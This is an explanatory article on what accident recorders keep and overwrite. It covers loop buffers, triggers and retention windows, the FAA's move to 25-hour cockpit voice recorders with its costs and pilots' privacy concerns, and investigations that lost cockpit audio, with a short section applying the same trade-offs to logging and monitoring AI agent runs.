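# What accident recorders keep and overwrite: loop buffers, triggers and retention windows, from aircraft and cars to AI agents

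## How a recorder decides what to keep

On the evening of 13 January 2023, an American Airlines Boeing 777 crossed a runway without clearance at New York's John F. Kennedy airport, in front of a Delta Air Lines jet that had begun its takeoff and had to brake. The American crew then flew on to London. Their cockpit voice recorder (CVR) keeps only the most recent hours of cockpit sound and radio traffic, so during the flight it recorded over everything the pilots had said at the runway.

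An accident recorder is a device or program that stores data about how a machine is working, so that investigators can later find out what went wrong. Most have limited memory and overwrite the oldest data to make room for new data, so a recording survives only if something stops the overwriting or copies it elsewhere in time. The American jet's recorder was working, but it could hold only two hours. *Runway Incursion and Rejected Takeoff* (2024), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), attributes the loss of the pilots' conversation to that limit. The investigators had only the pilots' own recollections of it, which nobody took down until about a month later.

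### The parts of a recorder

A recorder collects data through sensors. These include a microphone in an airliner, usually on the overhead panel between the two pilots, an accelerometer in a car, and a line of code that records what a program is doing. The data first go into a loop buffer, a memory of fixed size in which each new entry replaces the oldest one. When a set condition, called a trigger, is met, the recorder saves what is in the buffer. Some recorders have no trigger and preserve the latest data only if they stop recording, for example when they lose electrical power. Saved data are stored in permanent memory, which keeps its contents without power, and may be locked against overwriting or deletion. Someone then has to retrieve the data and convert them into a readable form. For American cockpit recordings, this happens at an NTSB laboratory.

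Cars keep the buffer separate from permanent memory. The event data recorder (EDR) is the function in a vehicle that saves seconds of driving data around a crash. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), the United Nations rules for approving EDRs in cars and vans, defines "capturing" data as buffering them in temporary, volatile storage, which the recorder updates at regular intervals and which loses its contents when the power fails. "Recording" means saving the captured data to non-volatile storage for later retrieval. A car on the road therefore captures data all the time but rarely records any. Investigators' tools cannot read data that were only captured, so they find nothing from a collision that did not meet a trigger. The regulation also requires a yes-or-no entry showing whether the recorder saved the complete file, which is a sensible precaution because the copying happens during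 a crash.

A CVR has no such division. Its loop keeps its contents when it loses power, so stopping the recorder is enough to preserve the recording.

### The loop buffer as an algorithm

A loop buffer with N slots, numbered 0 to N − 1, needs only one moving part, a number *i* that marks the write position:

1. Set *i* to 0.
2. When a new entry arrives, store it in slot *i*, replacing whatever is there.
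3. Set *i* to (*i* + 1) mod N, so that after the last slot the position wraps around to 0.
4. Return to step 2.

In a loop buffer with eight slots, entries 1 to 8 fill slots 0 to 7. Entry 9 then replaces entry 1 in slot 0, and entries 10 and 11 replace entries 2 and 3. The write position is now slot 3, which holds entry 4, the oldest entry left. Reading once around the buffer from there gives entries 4 to 11 in order. The recorder never runs out of space and never has to move old data to make room for new.

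When a loop buffer is full, it can either overwrite its oldest data or stop recording. The Linux kernel's documentation describes both modes for its ring buffer, which is another name for a loop buffer. Overwriting loses the oldest events, while stopping loses the most recent. An accident recorder that stopped when full would hold only the first hours after someone last emptied it, so it would usually miss the accident.

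How far back the buffer reaches is its retention window, W. It equals the capacity C divided by the data rate R:

W = C / R

Suppose a microphone channel produces 16,000 two-byte samples a second, or 32,000 bytes a second. A memory of 230.4 million bytes then holds 7,200 seconds, or two hours, of audio. If four such channels share that memory, it holds only the last thirty minutes. Keeping 25 hours of a single channel takes 2.88 billion bytes.

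The retention window measures recording time, which may differ from clock time. A CVR in a parked aircraft with the power off overwrites nothing, so its recording can remain intact for days. In software, the recording rate also varies, so a fixed amount of memory covers a longer period when traffic is light than when it is heavy. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a paper on recording requests as they pass through large computer systems, uses the term "event horizon" for the retention window, the time between writing data and overwriting them. In the system it describes, nobody sets this window directly, because it depends on the amount of memory and the traffic.

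### Three designs

A recorder can overwrite its oldest data until something stops it, save a stretch of data when a trigger fires, or keep everything for a fixed period.

A cockpit voice recorder (CVR) keeps only the most recent audio and records over the rest. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and runs until the aircraft powers down or someone deactivates the recorder. A catastrophic accident cuts the electrical power, which stops the recorder at about the right moment. After a milder incident, the crew has to stop it by hand on landing, and people sometimes forget or don't think of it. Nobody pulled the circuit breaker after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 landed without its door plug in January 2024, so the recording was overwritten (Los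 Angeles Times, 2024). If the electrical system fails some minutes before impact, a recorder without its own power misses the end of the flight, so the latest models carry a battery.

Zhang and colleagues explain their own system with the example of a dashboard camera, which uses the triggered design. The camera films continuously and saves the last hour when there is a sudden jolt. The buffer has to be running before the trigger because the events that led to a symptom are over by the time it appears. The saved stretch from before the trigger is called the pre-trigger window. Earthquake instruments save one too. Guralp Systems (2003), in the manual for a digitiser that turns a seismometer's signal into data, explains that the device adds some buffered seconds from before the trigger because a slowly building signal may set it off only after the first waves have arrived. It also saves some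 seconds from after the shaking dies down, to capture the end of the signal.

A recorder that keeps everything for a fixed period needs neither a trigger nor a stop. A company might store every log its servers write and delete each one after thirty days. The designer fixes the window, W, and has to buy enough capacity to hold it, C = R × W. Zhang and colleagues measured up to 200 megabytes a second from a single machine when they collected every trace (the detailed record of one request). At that rate, thirty days of traces take up about 518 terabytes per machine. People then have thirty days to recognise a problem and don't have to catch it while it is happening.

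Real systems combine the three methods. A triggered recorder contains a loop buffer that holds the most recent data, and an operator who keeps everything for a month may copy out and lock the few records an investigation needs.

### When the evidence survives

All three designs obey one condition. Let the relevant events begin at time *s*, and let someone or something preserve the record at time *t*. At that moment the recorder holds everything from *t* − W to *t*. The beginning of the story is among the contents only if *s* is no earlier than *t* − W, which is to say

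*t* − *s* ≤ W

The full evidence survives only if the time from the start of the relevant events to preservation is no longer than the retention window, W. That time is the sum of the lead-up, L, from the start of the relevant events to the event itself, and the detection delay, D, from the event until someone or something acts to preserve its record. The condition is therefore L + D ≤ W.

The American Airlines jet left the ramp at Kennedy at 20:34, and its nose crossed onto the runway at 20:44. Investigators most wanted the pilots' conversation from those ten minutes, because the captain had missed a turn while the crew were busy with takeoff calculations. A two-hour recorder would keep all of it only if someone stopped the recorder within an hour and fifty minutes of the crossing. By then the aircraft was on its way to London, a six-hour flight according to CBS News' *Investigators detail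 how an American Airlines jet crossed a runway*.

About two minutes after the crossing, a controller told the crew of a possible pilot deviation, and the captain telephoned the tower before departure. But the crew did not report the incident to the airline, and the captain knew of nothing in the company's manual that forbade them to leave. The NTSB learned of the incident the next day. Detection delay, as the condition uses it, ends only when somebody acts on the recorder, even if ten people in a control tower and a cockpit already know about the incident.

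Each aircraft also carried a flight data recorder, which stores such things as speed, control inputs and engine settings, and must hold at least 25 hours. Investigators recovered the runway incident from both flight data recorders but from neither CVR, because the CVRs had a shorter retention window and recorded over the incident during the same delay. The NTSB could therefore plot the two jets' speeds second by second, but could not check what was said in the American cockpit.

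When the delay is only a little too long, the loop overwrites the lead-up to the event but not the event itself. An investigator may then have a clear recording of the alarm and the response to it, but no record of the decisions that led to it.

Delays vary from one event to the next, so a designer has to think in shares. Measure D from the start of the relevant events, to fold in the lead-up, and the share of events whose record is lost, in whole or in part, is the probability that the delay exceeds the window:

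share lost = P(D > W)

Suppose that delays follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, with a mean of eight hours of recording time. The share of recordings lost with a window of W hours is then e^(−W/8). A two-hour window loses 78 percent and a 25-hour window loses 4 percent. Reducing the loss to 1 percent takes a window of about 37 hours.

The eight hours are invented, and the result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Suppose instead that one incident in ten comes to light only after weeks of further flying, and that the rest follow the same distribution as before. The two-hour window now loses 80 percent and the 25-hour window 14 percent. Ten of those 14 points are late discoveries, which a window of 37 or even 100 hours would also lose. The average delay is therefore a poor guide to the right window. The choice depends on how many incidents are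 discovered very late, and an operator is likely to have the worst statistics on these because some never come to light.

The causes that investigators give for real losses fit this condition. In a letter to the regulator, the NTSB (2024) attributed a series of overwritten recordings to crews taking time to recognise that an event was serious, or to flights continuing for more than two hours afterwards. Both lengthen D, and the board asked for a larger W. In 2018 its director of aviation safety, John DeLisi, argued that longer recordings would allow "more time for folks to recognize what happened" (AIAA, *NTSB Calls For Cockpit Voice Recorder Upgrades*, 2018). The FAA has since raised the minimum recording length from two hours to 25 for newly built aircraft.

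An automatic trigger reduces the window a recorder needs by shortening D. If a sensor detects the event and saves the buffer within a fraction of a second, D is close to zero, and the window has to cover little more than the lead-up. This is why a window of seconds is enough for a car. Zhang and colleagues think tens of seconds are enough in their software, because a trigger usually reaches a machine there within seconds or milliseconds. They acknowledge that this assumes the trigger fires quickly if it fires at all.

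### Missed events and false alarms

A trigger can fail to fire during an event that mattered (a missed event) or fire when nothing of interest has happened (a false alarm). After a missed event, the recorder keeps overwriting its buffer, and the data are gone within one window unless somebody steps in by hand. In the survival condition, the detection delay then grows from milliseconds to the time a person takes to step in, but the window is still the few seconds that were enough for automatic detection.

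When a recorder uses a threshold as its trigger, reducing missed events increases false triggers, and vice versa. The seismic digitiser compares a short-term and a long-term running average of ground motion, and triggers when the ratio of the short-term average to the long-term one exceeds a set value. With a ratio of four, average motion over the last second or so has to be four times the usual background. The short-term average keeps a single spike from triggering the device, and the long-term one adjusts for background noise at the site. The user chooses the ratio, and Guralp Systems warns that setting it too high misses events, while setting it too low lets passing noise trigger the recorder. No ratio eliminates both errors, because some small earthquakes and large lorries produce similar signals.

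A low trigger threshold causes more false alarms, which do little harm when memory is plentiful but take up room that real events need when it is scarce. UNECE requires a car's permanent memory to have space for at least three events. Once that is full, a new event overwrites the oldest unlocked one, unless the manufacturer has chosen a different order and told the authorities. A collision may meet the trigger, a change in velocity of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, but be too mild to fire an airbag, so its record stays unlocked. If the memory holds only three events and uses the default order, two later jolts that meet the trigger fill the remaining space, and a third overwrites the collision.

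The permanent memory is in effect another loop buffer, with whole events as its entries, and the formula for the window applies to it again: three places divided by four triggers a month gives about three weeks. If false alarms come at random, with an average of μ between the collision and the day somebody reads the memory, the collision survives as long as no more than two occur, which has probability

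e^(−μ) (1 + μ + μ²/2)

When the average number of false alarms rises from one to four, the share of such records that survive falls from 92 percent to 24 percent. A trigger that is too sensitive can therefore cause the loss of records of real events that it detected correctly.

Locks protect recordings from being overwritten, but they must be used sparingly. Locking a false alarm permanently takes up a storage slot, and once every slot is locked, the recorder can't save a new event. UNECE therefore reserves locks for strong signs of a crash, above all the firing of an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset, and lets data from such an event overwrite anything unlocked. If a recorder has to stop to preserve its data, a false alarm leaves a gap in the recording instead. A crew that pulls the CVR's circuit breaker over a minor event saves the last two hours but will have no recording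 of the next two.

### The same choices for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task. It might look up a customer's account, change an entry in a database and send an email. A run is one agent's work on one task, from first instruction to last action. The run's activity log records what the model was given, its reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

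The operator of such agents faces the same choices with different sensors. Activity logs take up storage and may contain customers' private data, which is a reason to delete them. The operator can keep every log for a fixed period, or save only the runs that meet a trigger and let most of the others go. But an agent that deletes the wrong records or sends a file to the wrong person produces no signal like a crash pulse, the sharp acceleration that a vehicle's sensors register in a collision. Its tool calls may all succeed. In place of an accelerometer, the operator can use a monitor, which is software, often another AI model, that reads a run and scores it for signs of trouble. The monitor also needs a threshold, so it too can miss events and raise false alarms. If it misses a bad run, the detection delay lasts until a person notices the damage, which for a wrong figure in a database may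 not be until somebody next needs to look it up.

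## The cockpit voice recorder's window, from thirty minutes to twenty-five hours

A cockpit voice recorder preserves an incident only if it stops before the recording is overwritten, so regulators can either press crews and airlines to stop it sooner or lengthen the loop. Over sixty years they have mostly lengthened the loop, from 30 minutes to two hours and now to 25 hours.

### Starting and stopping

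The FAA requires airlines to run the recorder continuously from the preflight checklist to the end of the final checklist. It often runs longer because it starts when the aircraft powers up and also records on the ground. If mechanics work on a parked aircraft with the power on, their conversation fills the loop and overwrites the recording of the flight.

Besides speech, the microphones pick up engine noise, stall warnings, the landing gear extending, and other clicks and pops, according to the FAA. Investigators can use these sounds to work out engine speed, some system failures and when events happened. The recorder also stores radio calls, automated weather broadcasts and the pilots' conversations with cabin and ground crew.

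Backup batteries in the latest designs keep the recorder running after an electrical failure in flight, but they may also do so after a crash has cut the aircraft's power. *Recorders installation and maintenance thereof*, a proposal by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covered both power supplies and automatic stopping. EASA's design standards call for recorders to stop automatically within ten minutes after a crash impact, but the agency now applies this only to recorders that hold less than 25 hours. Ten extra minutes overwrite a twelfth of a two-hour recording, whereas a 25-hour recorder would have to run for another 25 hours before it overwrote the crash.

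This automatic stop is the closest thing a CVR has to a trigger, and it responds only to an impact. If an aircraft lines up with an occupied taxiway and climbs away at the last moment, there is no impact to stop the recorder, so someone has to recognise the event as serious, remember the recorder and pull its circuit breaker.

### The duty to preserve

American law is clearer about keeping a recording than about stopping the recorder. Section 121.359(h) of the federal regulations, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, applies to airlines. If an airline must immediately report an accident or other occurrence to the NTSB, and the event "results in the termination of the flight", the airline must keep the recorded information for at least 60 days, or longer if the FAA or the NTSB asks.

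On a plain reading, the words about termination mean that the section does not cover an event after which the crew continues the flight, as the American Airlines crew did at Kennedy. A two-hour loop is most likely to overwrite the recording of an event when the flight continues. The duty to keep the recording for 60 days also does not help if nobody stopped the recorder on the first evening.

After the Alaska Airlines door plug accident, the NTSB concluded that the airline's procedures for saving the recording were ineffective. In July 2025 it recommended that the FAA require every operator with a CVR to add preservation steps to its standard procedures, emergency protocols and post-accident checklists, for ground staff as well as pilots. The FAA responded a year later with a safety alert that operators may choose whether to follow, *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026).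 It recommends that company manuals include an instruction to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after a reportable event, and suggests putting the instruction in the flight, maintenance and dispatch manuals so that someone is more likely to do it.

In Europe, EASA proposed a firmer but narrower duty to preserve recordings in *Amendment of requirements for flight recorders and underwater locating devices* (2014). Operators would need comprehensive procedures for preserving recorders after an accident or a serious incident, but the duty would be relaxed for lesser incidents that they have to report. EASA counted the smaller number of compulsory preservations as a saving. Fewer minor events would interrupt the recorders, but a recording could be lost when an event that looked minor turned out to matter.

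*Public Law 118–63* (2024), which renewed the FAA's mandate, requires the agency to issue regulations by May 2027 to ensure, as far as practicable, that nobody deliberately erases or tampers with a recording after a reportable event. Violations would carry civil and criminal penalties. Because the rule covers only deliberate acts, it doesn't address the most common way of losing a recording, which is that the crew forgets to pull the circuit breaker and the recorder overwrites it.

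### From tape to solid-state memory

When CVRs came into use in 1966, they held 30 minutes of sound. Early recorders used magnetic tape. In the formula W = C / R, a tape's capacity is its length and the rate is the speed at which it moves past the recording head, so a longer window needed either more tape or a slower speed, which made the sound worse. Solid-state memory, which stores sound digitally on chips, is much easier to expand. In 2014, EASA still found magnetic tape and magnetic wire in recorders on European aircraft, and considered both obsolete and unreliable.

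American airlines had until April 2012 to refit turbine-powered aircraft made before April 2010 with CVRs that keep at least two hours of sound. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air transport, called for two hours in all CVRs from 2016, according to EASA's 2013 proposal on flight recorders. By then regulators were already discussing a much longer loop. IFALPA's *Extension of Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Duration* (2015), a position paper by the international federation of pilots' associations, traces the demand for a longer loop to accident reports in which investigators found that the relevant sound had been overwritten.

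The European Union adopted the 25-hour requirement in December 2015, and ICAO followed with a matching standard in 2016. Both apply to aircraft built from January 2021 with a maximum takeoff weight above 27,000 kg (59,525 pounds), roughly large regional jets and bigger. ICAO's standard covers only commercial transport.

The United States took longer. In October 2018 the NTSB asked the FAA to require 25-hour recorders on new aircraft and to have existing aircraft refitted by January 2024. Flying's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours* reported that the FAA began work on a rule only after a 2023 safety summit on a run of close calls. The FAA published its proposal that December. Congress passed the 2024 act while the proposal was still open, and the final rule appeared on 2 February 2026. Until the act took effect, even a new heavy airliner could have a two-hour recorder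 if its owner flew it only in American airspace.

### Why twenty-five hours

EASA's documents show how it arrived at the length. In the hardest case, something goes wrong at takeoff on a flight of F hours and the crew leave the recorder running. After landing, the airline needs another M hours of recording time to learn of the event and stop the loop. The recording survives if the window is at least F + M hours, plus however much time before takeoff the investigators want.

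In 2013 EASA proposed a 15-hour window. Several commenters said this might not cover the whole of a very long flight. The agency agreed and raised the figure to 20 hours, although such flights were a small share of European traffic. It wanted the recorder to always hold the complete last flight, with enough time afterwards to preserve the recording. The requirement would apply only to new aircraft, which stay in service for decades, so EASA preferred a figure that would remain adequate. The increase required a third more memory, and the agency gave manufacturers an extra year.

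The table works out the margin M that each window leaves after an event at takeoff.

| Window | Margin after a 12-hour flight | Margin after an 18-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | none | none |
| 15 hours | 3 hours | none |
| 20 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 25 hours | 13 hours | 7 hours |

EASA's 2014 argument supports 20 hours, but the law that followed a year and a half later required 25. Flight data recorders already had to hold 25 hours, and having both recorders cover the same period may have been one reason for the higher figure. It was also the top of a range under discussion at the time. L3Harris (2020), which makes and sells the recorders, quotes ICAO on the need for "15 to 25 hours" and the NTSB on flights of up to 12 hours.

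The aircraft makers ATR and Bombardier, together with the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, questioned whether privately operated aircraft needed 25-hour recorders, since many of them make short trips. The FAA cited cases in which a reportable incident happened on the first leg and the aircraft flew several more before anyone reported it. The FAA's argument is better, because several short flights can fill a recorder as easily as one long one. If a regional aircraft has its power on for ten hours a day, a two-hour recorder overwrites the morning's first flight before lunch, while a 25-hour recorder keeps it until the third day. AIN's *NTSB Calls for 25-hour CVRs* (2018) reports that the NTSB had made a similar case against ICAO's weight limit, arguing that the risk of losing the recording is equal in lighter aircraft, which include many regional models.

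AIN's *FAA SAFO Recommends Operators Save CVR Recordings* (2026) is too hopeful in suggesting that overwriting should not be an issue on aircraft with the new recorders. The FAA's list of lost recordings includes one incident where investigators were notified after 46 hours and another where they were notified after four days. A 25-hour loop would have kept those recordings only if the aircraft had been without power for much of that time, or if somebody at the airline had acted to save them before notifying the investigators.

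### Which aircraft, and by when

American aviation regulations divide operators into numbered parts. Part 121 covers the airlines, part 135 charter and commuter flights, part 125 certain large aircraft outside airline service, and part 91 general operations, including most business jets. The new requirement takes effect at different times for these groups and applies only to aircraft that already had to carry a CVR.

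| Aircraft | 25 hours required |
|---|---|
| Part 121, or transport category with 30 or more passenger seats | if built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Parts 91, 125 and 135, 59,525 pounds or more, 29 or fewer seats | if built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Parts 91, 125 and 135, 59,524 pounds or less | if built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing aircraft in the first row's classes | by 16 May 2030, whatever the build date |

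"Transport category" is the certification class for airliners and other large aircraft. Congress set the first date at one year after the act became law, so the FAA could not move it, even though it had passed more than eight months before the final rule came out. The FAA set the other two dates after manufacturers asked for more time to certify new equipment for their lighter models, which had never been subject to the European or ICAO requirement.

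In May 2026 the FAA (2026) corrected what it called typographical, grammatical and formatting errors in the rule. One correction changed "or" to "and" in a paragraph on charter aircraft. The February text had applied the 2027 date to aircraft of 59,525 pounds or more "or" with 29 or fewer seats, which, read literally, would have brought small charter aircraft under the requirement two years early.

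The 2030 deadline comes from the act alone, since the FAA left retrofitting out of its rule. In August 2026 the FAA reminded operators, in *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, that the deadline is enforceable without further regulation. The deadline does not cover most business jets or small charter aircraft. A light jet built in January 2029 may carry a two-hour recorder for its whole life, and aircraft can stay in service for more than 40 years (NTSB, 2024). The FAA counts 23,273 American aircraft that need a CVR, and airlines fly 7,809 of them. Except for those with 30 or more seats, many of the other 15,464 can keep their short loops until they are retired.

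### What the longer loop costs

For a new aircraft, the cost of the rule is the difference in price between two similar recorders. In its market research, the FAA found that this difference ranged from almost nothing to $5,209. The agency applied the highest figure to all the aircraft it expects manufacturers to build over 20 years, for a total of about $151 million. Economists give later spending less weight, so at a discount rate of 7 percent a year the total falls to $69.7 million, or $6.6 million annually. At 3 percent, the total is $103.7 million.

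The FAA thinks even this estimate is too high, because buyers often negotiate a discount, the price gap may close once two-hour models go out of production, and many of the aircraft in the total would have carried 25-hour recorders anyway to fly abroad. But some costs are missing from the estimate. Gulfstream cited the cost of certifying the new recorders in its aircraft. ATR expected that operators would need new equipment to download the data and that downloads would take three to five times as long. The FAA had no figures for certification or equipment, and it regarded the download time as trivial compared with an investigation that lasts weeks or months.

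The FAA could not estimate how many accidents the extra sound would prevent, so it calculated how many deaths the rule would have to prevent to match its cost. Using the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.7 million per prevented death, it concluded that five at any time in the next 20 years would be enough. This comparison discounts the costs at 7 percent but does not discount the value of the prevented deaths. If those deaths are spread evenly over the period and discounted at the same rate, the rule has to prevent nearly ten, or roughly one every two years, to break even. That is nearly twice the FAA's figure, though still small compared with the toll of one airliner crash.

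Retrofitting costs more per aircraft because the owner has to pay the full price of a new recorder to replace one that still works. The FAA multiplied a catalogue price of $25,000 by all 23,273 aircraft and got about $582 million, before discounting and without labour. That is nearly four times the comparable total of $151 million for new aircraft.

The NTSB and L3Harris both told the FAA that it had counted too many aircraft. The comparison below uses the same $25,000 price for all three counts.

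| Count by | Aircraft | Which aircraft | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 23,273 | all that need a CVR | $582 million |
| NTSB | 13,500 | multi-engine turbine aircraft with 10 or more seats | $338 million |
| L3Harris | 8,243 | commercial aircraft | $206 million |

Much of the disagreement is about which aircraft should be refitted. To limit the burden on owners, the NTSB confined its recommendation to aeroplanes that must carry a flight data recorder as well as a CVR, a requirement that begins at roughly 10 seats. The FAA also counted aircraft with six to nine seats that need two pilots, and freighters, which have no passenger seats. It therefore estimated the cost of refitting everything, which the NTSB had not proposed.

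The NTSB had better grounds for its other complaints. The FAA's original analysis counted aircraft that would retire during a five-year retrofit, and it cited downtime and labour even though it accepted that the new units usually fit where the old ones were. Owners could replace the recorders during routine maintenance. L3Harris, which makes recorders and so knows the market but has an interest in sales, added that buyers pay less than the catalogue price. The company also used a Canadian analysis to estimate the benefits of a retrofit at $191 million over ten years. The FAA declined to adopt that figure because it could not attribute future safety improvements to cockpit recordings alone. It conceded that recorders would be easy to replace on many modern aircraft, but maintained that older aircraft might need extra work and parts.

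Congress settled the argument over airline aircraft by imposing the 2030 deadline. At the FAA's price, new recorders for all 7,809 aircraft would cost about $195 million, or less if some retire or already have one. The NBAA (2026), which represents business aviation, supported the rule for new aircraft and encouraged its members to consider a 25-hour recorder when upgrading existing aircraft.

### The pilots' objections

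A short loop also protects privacy, because within two hours it deletes nearly everything the crew say. Of the 114 comments the FAA received on its proposal, 37 raised privacy. They came from individual pilots and from unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association, the Allied Pilots Association, the Independent Pilots Association and the Teamsters.

The most common worry was that someone would pass recordings on without authority. A second group feared punishment. The Independent Pilots Association wrote that some countries already use cockpit recordings to prosecute crews, contrary to ICAO's rules on accident investigation, and other commenters expected employers or litigants to use recordings against crews in similar ways. The Teamsters and several individuals argued that pilots would begin to guard their speech. Airlines train crews to question one another and voice doubts early, a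 practice known as crew resource management. If pilots censor themselves because an employer might misread a remark, the recorder could make flying less safe.

Three individuals raised the objection most specific to the longer window, that it may expose the conversations of pilots who had nothing to do with the accident. After a landing accident, a two-hour recording contains the end of that flight, but a 25-hour recording may also contain the previous day's flights, perhaps with different pilots.

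None of these comments, as the FAA summarises them, measured how recording changes what pilots say. The FAA expects official investigations to use recorder data in about 75 cases a year, from a fleet of some 28,000 aircraft. As a rough estimate from these figures, if every case yielded a full 25 hours, investigators would obtain 1,875 hours of cockpit sound a year, or about four minutes per aircraft. Two-hour recorders would yield about 20 seconds per aircraft. Investigators would obtain much more sound with the longer recordings, but a pilot's chance of being heard by a federal investigator would remain very small.

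The FAA's reply dealt mainly with its own conduct. Its regulations forbid it to use a recording to fine a pilot or act against their licence, and further rules protect recordings that operators supply voluntarily. It said it knew of no report that it had ever misused or leaked a recording, and that longer recordings would not change how it handled them. It judged that the value to investigators outweighed the privacy risk from recordings in its possession.

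Once the FAA returns a recorder to its owner, however, it has no control over what the owner does with the contents. The agency said this was outside its jurisdiction and advised commenters to take their concerns to the operators, though many pilots fear how those operators, as their employers, will use the recordings.

The 2024 act gives airline pilots more protection than the FAA's reply suggests. It forbids the FAA and the operator of a covered aircraft from using a CVR recording in disciplinary proceedings against flight crew. "Covered" has the same meaning as in the retrofit requirement, so the ban protects airline crews but not the pilots of most business jets and small charter aircraft, who will also fly with 25-hour recorders. The act doesn't resolve the fear of prosecution, because it instructs the FAA to write rules that allow only government bodies to use recordings but include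 criminal investigation among the permitted uses. In civil cases, a separate federal statute requires a party seeking the recording to show that a fair trial requires it, and the court must then confine its use to the proceedings.

Airlines might also want to listen to recordings when nothing has gone wrong. After the Colgan Air crash near Buffalo in 2009, the NTSB recommended that operators periodically review cockpit recordings for departures from procedure, with safeguards against using them to punish pilots. According to AVweb's *NTSB: Use CVR Tapes To Check On Pilots*, the pilots' unions vehemently opposed this, arguing that it would invade privacy and discourage open talk about safety. In its 2024 letter, the NTSB still saw safety benefits in non-punitive reviews. A 25-hour recorder would make these reviews much easier, since a technician could collect a day or more of flying in one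 download. If the FAA strictly follows the act's wording on government use, airlines will not be allowed to conduct them.

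## Investigations that lost the cockpit recording

In its January 2024 letter to the FAA, the NTSB counted the investigations in which the loop had overwritten a cockpit recording it wanted. The count began with an Air Canada jet that nearly landed on an occupied taxiway in San Francisco in 2017. The board found 33 other events with overwritten recordings, the earliest from 2002. At least 14 more followed between June 2019 and January 2024. Seven of those were runway incursions in 2023, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was on a runway at the wrong time. The NTSB's final report on the door plug accident, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), brings the count since 2018 to 22.

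The kinds of events also changed. The 34 earlier cases, which *A Boost for CVRs* (Werfelman, 2018) lists individually, included 13 encounters with turbulence and only one near-collision between aircraft, the Air Canada incident. Of the 22 later cases, three involved turbulence, ten were runway incursions, and one was a landing on the wrong runway.

The losses also rose from about two a year to more than three. Some of that rise may reflect what the board chooses to investigate. Its director of aviation safety, John DeLisi, told AIAA's source in 2018 that investigators now had "the luxury" of studying in depth an event that hurt nobody, because fatal airline accidents had become rare. The counts are probably too low, because investigators sometimes don't ask for the recording after an encounter with bad weather, expecting the rest of the flight to have overwritten it.

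### Long flights and late action

The NTSB says the recordings were lost because an event was recognized late or the flight continued for a long time after it. In 17 of the 34 earlier cases, the loop overwrote the event during the rest of the same flight, and in the other 17 it did so while the aircraft remained in operation.

According to Werfelman, 56 percent of US flights in 2017 lasted more than two hours, so a two-hour recorder would have overwritten the takeoff before landing on more than half of them. In 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew past its destination, Minneapolis, after its pilots had made no radio calls for 77 minutes. The flight went on for another 131 minutes after the crew realised where they were, but its recorder held only 30 minutes. It would have needed to hold nearly three and a half hours to keep all 77 minutes. Investigators established that conversations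 and activities unrelated to the flight had distracted the pilots, but not how the distraction began or why it lasted so long.

The other reason, late recognition, does not fully describe some cases. In June 2002 a FedEx cargo jet had a flight control malfunction on approach to Subic Bay in the Philippines. Its crew declared an emergency and diverted to Manila, so they knew that something serious had happened. But the recorder kept running until the captain returned to the aircraft and told mechanics to pull the circuit breaker. By then it had overwritten both the malfunction and the landing.

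That August the NTSB asked the FAA to make airlines put this step on a checklist. The FAA instead advised them to do so in an April 2003 notice. Werfelman reports 14 more such losses after that. The next three cases show how much time can pass after an event before anyone deals with the recorder.

### San Francisco, July 2017

Air Canada flight 759, an Airbus A320 with 140 people on board, approached San Francisco from Toronto shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017. The airport had closed the left-hand of two parallel runways for the night, and that runway's lights were off. The pilots expected to see two lit runways and to land on the right-hand one, 28R. The two lit strips they saw were 28R and a taxiway beside it. They lined up with the taxiway, where four airliners were waiting to take off.

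The Flight Safety Foundation, drawing on the official investigation, reconstructs the approach from the radio recording and flight data:

- **23:55:45.** At 300 feet, the crew tell the tower that they see lights across the runway and ask whether they may land.
- **23:55:52.** The controller replies that nobody else is on 28R. A second after the crew acknowledge this, a pilot on the taxiway asks over the radio, "Where is that guy going?"
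- **23:56:03.** The A320 passes over the first waiting aircraft at 100 feet.
- **23:56:05.** Its pilots advance the throttles. The aircraft comes down to 60 feet over the second airliner before climbing away.

The crew landed normally on their second approach. They were slow to report the incident, and by the time they did, the aircraft had made another flight and recorded over the cockpit audio, according to CBS News' *SFO Close-Call Points Out Need for Faster Reporting of Aviation Incidents*. KQED attributes the loss to the NTSB not hearing of the incident for nearly two days, but the recorder kept only two hours of audio, so the recording was gone long before then.

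Investigators wanted to know why the pilots had missed the runway, and especially whether they had discussed the closure in their approach briefing. Neither pilot could remember whether they had. About a week after the incident, the captain said he had seen the closure notice before the flight. Several weeks later, he said they had also discussed it before leaving Toronto. The first officer could not recall seeing the notice. He also could not explain why he had failed to enter the frequency of the runway's instrument landing system, a radio beam that would have shown the aircraft was off to one side.

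A recording would have shown what the pilots said in the approach briefing, but it probably would not have included the Toronto conversation, which took place hours before the landing and possibly outside the cockpit.

The investigators still had the flight data, the radio calls and other witnesses' accounts. The crew of a Boeing 737 that had landed four minutes earlier said that the lit taxiway had looked to them, too, as if it could be a runway. The NTSB concluded that the Air Canada pilots mistook the taxiway for the runway because they did not know about the closure, having reviewed the notices poorly before the flight and during the approach briefing. The flight data was enough to establish where the aircraft went, but the finding about the briefing depends largely on what two tired pilots could remember.

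### Austin, February 2023

On 4 February 2023, a Southwest Airlines 737 was leaving Austin for Cancún in dense fog as a FedEx 767 approached the same runway. According to the NTSB's *Runway Incursion and Overflight* (2024), the controller, who could not see the 737, cleared it for takeoff at 06:38:58, when the FedEx aircraft was 3.9 miles from the runway. The Southwest crew taxied into position on the runway and, at 06:39:55, stopped for 19 seconds to run up the engines, a check for ice. The FedEx aircraft was a mile and a half away when they stopped.

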